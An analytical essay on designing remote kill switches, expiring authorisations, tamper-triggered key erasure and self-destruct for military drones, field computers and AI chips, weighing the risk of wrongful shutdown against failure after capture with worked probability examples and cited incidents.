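Zittrain worried in Scientific American that a kill switch might fail when its owner needed it, and worried more that it might work when it shouldn't. The usual way of reducing one risk increases the other.

Rocket engineers know this problem because they may have to destroy a rocket that veers off course. To make sure they can, they install two independent sets of equipment, either of which can end the flight. NASA (2023) warns that the second set does nothing to prevent a false firing. A false firing ruins the mission if the rocket has no crew, but on a crewed rocket it could kill the astronauts before they escape, so NASA requires a design in which even two faults together can't set off the explosive charges.

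Suppose a drone's receiver misses 1 in 100 genuine shutdown commands and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly shutting the drone down during a mission. If the drone has two receivers and either can shut it down, the chance of missing a genuine command falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of a false shutdown rises to about 1 in 500. If both receivers have to agree, the chance of a false shutdown falls to 1 in a million, but the chance of missing a genuine command rises to about 1 in 50. These figures assume that the receivers fail independently, which they won't if an enemy sends both the same false command.

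### Five designs compared

Some designs have no receiver that could accept a false command, but they have other weaknesses. In the table, a replayed command is a genuine one that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

| Design | Enemy jams the link | Enemy forges or replays a command | Enemy takes over the control centre | Sensor errs | Enemy captures the device before anyone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
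| Remote kill command | Command doesn't arrive | Signature and serial number block it | Enemy can shut down the whole fleet | No effect | Captor can use the device until someone sends the command |
| Expiring authorisation | Owner's devices stop when their permission runs out | Same checks block a false renewal | Enemy can stop renewals or renew captured devices | Faulty clock or counter ends permission too early or too late | Captor can use the device until its permission runs out |
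| Erasure by tamper sensor | No effect | No command to forge | No effect | Healthy device loses its keys, or captured one keeps them | Device erases its keys only if the captor disturbs the sensor |
| Refusal of service by the network | Owner loses the service anyway | False identity may get in if the checks are weak | Enemy can shut out the fleet or admit captured devices | No effect | Captor has access until the owner removes the device from the list |
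| Carrying nothing secret | Device loses whatever it needs from a distant server | No shutdown to trigger | Enemy may reach the secrets stored there | No effect | Captor gets usable hardware but few secrets |

A drone is best designed to carry nothing secret when the mission allows it, but one that has to recognise targets without a communications link must carry a model. Refusing service, as SpaceX did with its Starlink allowlist, affects only functions that need the network.

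An owner can combine designs, such as a tamper sensor that triggers if captors open the case and an authorisation that expires even if they don't. However, each added trigger is another way for a healthy device to shut down by mistake.

### What signatures can't prevent

A drone needs only a public key to check the signature on a command, so a captor who extracts that key from one drone can't use it to forge a shutdown command for the others.

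A signature alone doesn't stop replay, because a recorded command still has a valid one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes permits for running AI chips that each name their intended device and have a serial number that rises with every permit, so the device can reject old ones. Both features would also suit shutdown commands. A random challenge, as in attestation, would also stop replays, but a serial number is better for a drone that listens without transmitting.

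These checks fail if an enemy steals the signing key or, as with KA-SAT, takes over the control centre. They also don't help a real command get through jamming. The owner still can't learn from them when to send one, since even attestation can't show who is holding the device.

A thief who steals a key that signs kill commands can shut down the fleet. If the key signs renewals instead, the thief can keep captured devices running but can't directly stop the owner's devices. To stop those, an attacker would have to prevent renewals, for example by destroying the key and every backup. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key.

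### When silence shuts a device down

Petrie proposes a switch inside the powerful AI chips used in data centres. The switch relies on expiring permits because an "off" signal, like a remote wipe, may never reach a chip that is offline and shielded.

An enemy who jams the link can stop a kill command from reaching the devices it has captured. If devices instead rely on an authorisation that expires unless it is renewed over the link, the same jamming disables devices that the owner still has, and the enemy doesn't need to break any encryption or forge anything.

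Petrie's chip counts calculations instead of hours, so it doesn't need a clock that a captor might set back. Its allowance is zero when it starts up, rises with each valid permit and falls as the chip calculates. Cutting the power erases any remaining allowance, both for a captor and for a soldier who has to change a field computer's battery in a trench where signals are jammed. Petrie suggests issuing permits that last for days and carrying new ones to the chips by hand if the network fails.

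Petrie's design also has the problem that NASA described. It would put thousands of separate locks in each chip, each controlling an essential function, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them. But a lock that fails by accident can spoil the chip's work. If a chip had 10,000 locks and each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, there would be about a 1 percent chance that at least one would fail. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could block legitimate use, and expects chipmakers to control them with the methods they already use for other parts of a chip.

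Rocket Lab, a launch company, lost its first Electron rocket in May 2017 because safety officials treated a loss of contact as a failure. Four minutes after lift-off, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket, so the officials followed their procedures and ended the flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). The rocket was 224 kilometres up and flying normally. SpaceNews reports that a contractor had set up the equipment wrongly.

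The officials' rule was still reasonable, because a rocket that nobody can track might be heading for a town. American test ranges make the same choice. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires a termination system to be at least 99.9 percent reliable. It allows a single fault that could wrongly end a flight, provided the fault endangers nobody and the vehicle's operator formally accepts the risk to the mission. In battle, however, a lost signal often means jamming, and a wrongful shutdown can get people killed.

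The standard allows some drones to delay a loss-of-signal shutdown until both the ordinary control link and a separate safety link have failed. This prevents one broken radio from triggering a shutdown, but an enemy may be able to jam both links.

### Sensors that mistake an accident for a captor

IBM (2021) warns buyers of its 4769, a security card for servers, that "tampering or accident" can trigger the card's sensors. The card then erases its own key and never works again. Removing its batteries has the same effect. IBM tells owners to protect the key by keeping the card between 5 and 40°C in use and between 1 and 60°C in storage. A vehicle parked outdoors in a Ukrainian winter would often be colder than that. IBM built the card for server rooms, and an army couldn't simply install one in a vehicle.

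Rare false alarms also add up, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out about clusters of thousands of AI chips. If an army had 5,000 field computers and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any day, it would lose an average of one computer every two days.

A graded response can avoid some of these losses. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, the company's Luna security modules only log a warning when they get slightly too hot or cold, but lock if the temperature becomes extreme or someone opens the case. By default, a security officer can then clear the alarm and put the module back into service with its contents intact, though the owner can choose automatic erasure instead.

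A locked module still contains its secrets when the enemy captures it. A field device could lock first, then erase its keys if no officer cleared the alarm within an hour, provided that cutting the power also erased them.

### The break-even chance of a wrongful shutdown

An owner can compare the harm that a switch prevents with the harm it causes. The switch pays when

p × s × L > q × W

where p is the chance that the enemy captures the device, s is the chance that the switch then works, and L is the loss it avoids. On the other side, q is the chance of a wrongful shutdown and W is the loss from it.

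The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a device has a 0.10 chance of being captured over a month. If it is captured, its kill switch works half the time, and when it works it saves the owner 20 units of loss. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 unit. A wrongful shutdown causes a loss of 100 units, because it stops the device while soldiers are relying on it. If the chance of a wrongful shutdown over the month is q, the expected harm is q × 100 units. The switch is therefore worth having only if q is below 0.01.

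The result depends heavily on whether the switch works after capture. If captors usually block the command and s falls to 0.1, the break-even chance drops to 1 in 500. With the other numbers at their original values, the chance rises to 1 in 20 if the enemy captures half the devices instead of a tenth. A switch therefore suits a drone that often comes down behind enemy lines better than it suits a computer in a command post.

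An army can estimate p from its past losses, but q is much harder because it depends partly on an enemy's choices. An enemy who gained control of the switch would probably save it for the start of an offensive, so the owner should set W at the cost of a shutdown on the worst possible day, not an average one.

### One false command for a thousand devices

Averages also don't distinguish between losing a few devices regularly and losing all of them at once. Suppose an army has 1,000 devices, each with a 0.5 percent chance of a wrongful shutdown in a month. That is half the break-even figure, so the switch seems worthwhile. If the shutdowns are independent, the army loses about five devices a month and almost never as many as 20.

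Now suppose that the 0.5 percent is the monthly chance that one false command stops all 1,000 devices. The average is still five devices a month, but in nearly every month none stop, and when a false command does come, all of them stop at once. The chance of this happening at least once in five years is about 26 percent.

The total loss would also be more than 1,000 times the loss from one shutdown, because other drones can take over the work when five stop but not when all of them do. If losing them all at once raised the loss per device from 100 units to 1,000, the break-even chance would fall to 1 in 1,000, and a switch with a 0.5 percent chance of wrongful shutdown would do more harm than good.

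On 11 March 2026, attackers got into the Microsoft Intune system that Stryker, an American medical technology company, used to manage its devices, and wiped data from thousands of them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attack temporarily disrupted manufacturing, orders and shipping, and materially affected the company's earnings for the quarter. Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility.

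The attack supports Nvidia's argument that kill switches create "single points of failure", but it also weakens the company's distinction between hardware switches and optional software. Stryker's management system was software under the customer's control, and it became dangerous once attackers gained that control.

Nvidia's objection to secrecy is easier to answer. The Range Commanders Council forbids hidden features and backdoors in termination software and requires independent testing before approval. An army could demand the same of any switch it bought, though testing wouldn't protect the switch from someone with a stolen key.

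### Separate keys and second signatures

A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for drastic actions such as wiping devices. It also advised limiting which actions each administrator can take, and on which devices. American bank examiners already expect more than one person to approve certain critical changes, according to American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings*.

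Requiring a second officer to approve a shutdown command protects against one stolen account, one disloyal officer or one mistake, but not against attackers who control the server that counts the approvals. A drone would be safer if it did the checking itself, using two signatures made on separate computers. Finding a second officer also takes time, during which a captor can use the drone. An army could let one officer shut down a single drone and require two for a larger group.

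If two officers must sign a kill command, either can prevent a wrongful shutdown by refusing. But when a device runs on an authorisation that expires, requiring both officers to sign the renewal can cause a wrongful shutdown, because the device stops if either is out of reach. Letting any two of five officers sign would make this less likely.

Separate keys limit the damage from a single theft. Petrie recommends a different key for each batch of chips. If an army divided 1,000 drones into 20 equal groups, a thief with one group's key could stop 50 of them. If every drone had its own key, the thief could stop only one. This protection disappears if the army keeps all the keys on the same computer.

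If the switch is in exported equipment, the parties who sign its commands may be governments. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main objection to remotely disabling AI chips is political, because whoever holds the switch has power over every country that uses the chips. Requiring several countries to agree would spread that power, but nobody has yet designed such a scheme in detail.

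### Partial shutdown and time limits

A wrongful shutdown does less damage if the device keeps its basic functions. A drone could erase its AI model's key, its stored routes and its credentials but still let a pilot steer it home. A tablet could lose its access to the battlefield map and still work as a radio.

In the worked example, suppose partial shutdown lowers the loss caused by a wrongful shutdown from 100 units to 10. It also lowers the loss avoided from 20 to 15, because a captor gets a drone that still flies. The break-even chance is then 0.10 × 0.5 × 15 / 10, or 7.5 percent, compared with 1 percent for a complete shutdown. An owner who isn't sure how well the control centre is protected has good reason to prefer the partial version.

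Designers have to choose carefully which functions keep working after a shutdown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND scheme in which an AI chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its permit expires. A drone that normally analyses 30 pictures a second would then manage one every 3.3 seconds, and at 100 kilometres per hour it would travel more than 90 metres between pictures. It could neither follow a target nor navigate safely by camera. Switching off target recognition while leaving the flight controls at full speed would be more useful to the owner, particularly if the two run on separate chips.

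Matching a permission's time limit to the mission reduces the danger from jamming. A one-way attack drone can receive permission at launch for its whole flight, so it never needs a renewal that an enemy could jam. A field computer that works for weeks should renew its permission early, like the tanks that renewed 30-day permissions every day, because jamming could stop it almost immediately if it waited until the last hour.

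### Explosive self-destruction

An explosive charge can destroy the airframe as well as the data, so it might have prevented Iran from copying the RQ-170's shape. But NASA calls explosive termination systems "fail-destruct" rather than fail-safe. A false trigger can kill the soldier carrying the drone, and a charge that doesn't go off endangers whoever finds the wreck.

Ankel, in *Russian soldiers captured a Ukrainian exploding drone*, relays a Kyiv Post report that Russian soldiers took over an attack drone's controls, landed it in Kursk, and were killed when it blew up as they photographed it. The story comes from one source in Ukrainian military intelligence. The drone was built to explode on impact, so the blast doesn't prove that it had a separate charge to prevent capture.

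Civilians also approach wreckage. In April 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov reported that Shahed drones had come down intact in several regions of Ukraine and later exploded, killing five local residents who had gone to the crash sites (Ukrinform's *Five killed in Ukraine as downed Russian Shahed drones detonate*). He did not know why they had exploded, and a damaged fuse is as plausible as a deliberate delay. Knowing the type of drone doesn't make it safe to approach, because Ukrainians increasingly find warheads inside Gerbera drones, which Russia used to fly for reconnaissance (Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones set their own detonators at altitude*).

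These deaths came from attack drones, which are dangerous to recover whether or not they have a self-destruct charge. Adding a charge to a reconnaissance drone or a field computer would create the same danger where there was none. The owner's troops would face it most often, since they store, repair and transport the devices every day. Bomb-disposal teams would also have to treat every wreck as live.

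There are less dangerous ways to stop a drone or protect its contents. The Range Commanders Council suggests that moving an aircraft's control surfaces to end controlled flight may be preferable to explosives, although this leaves a wreck for the enemy to study. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses destroying only the chip, which would need far less energy than destroying the aircraft but could still start a fire beside a drone's battery. Zeroization hurts nobody, and after a false alarm the owner can load a new key if the device allows it. If anyone can buy most of the drone's parts, blowing up the airframe in addition to zeroizing gains the owner very little.
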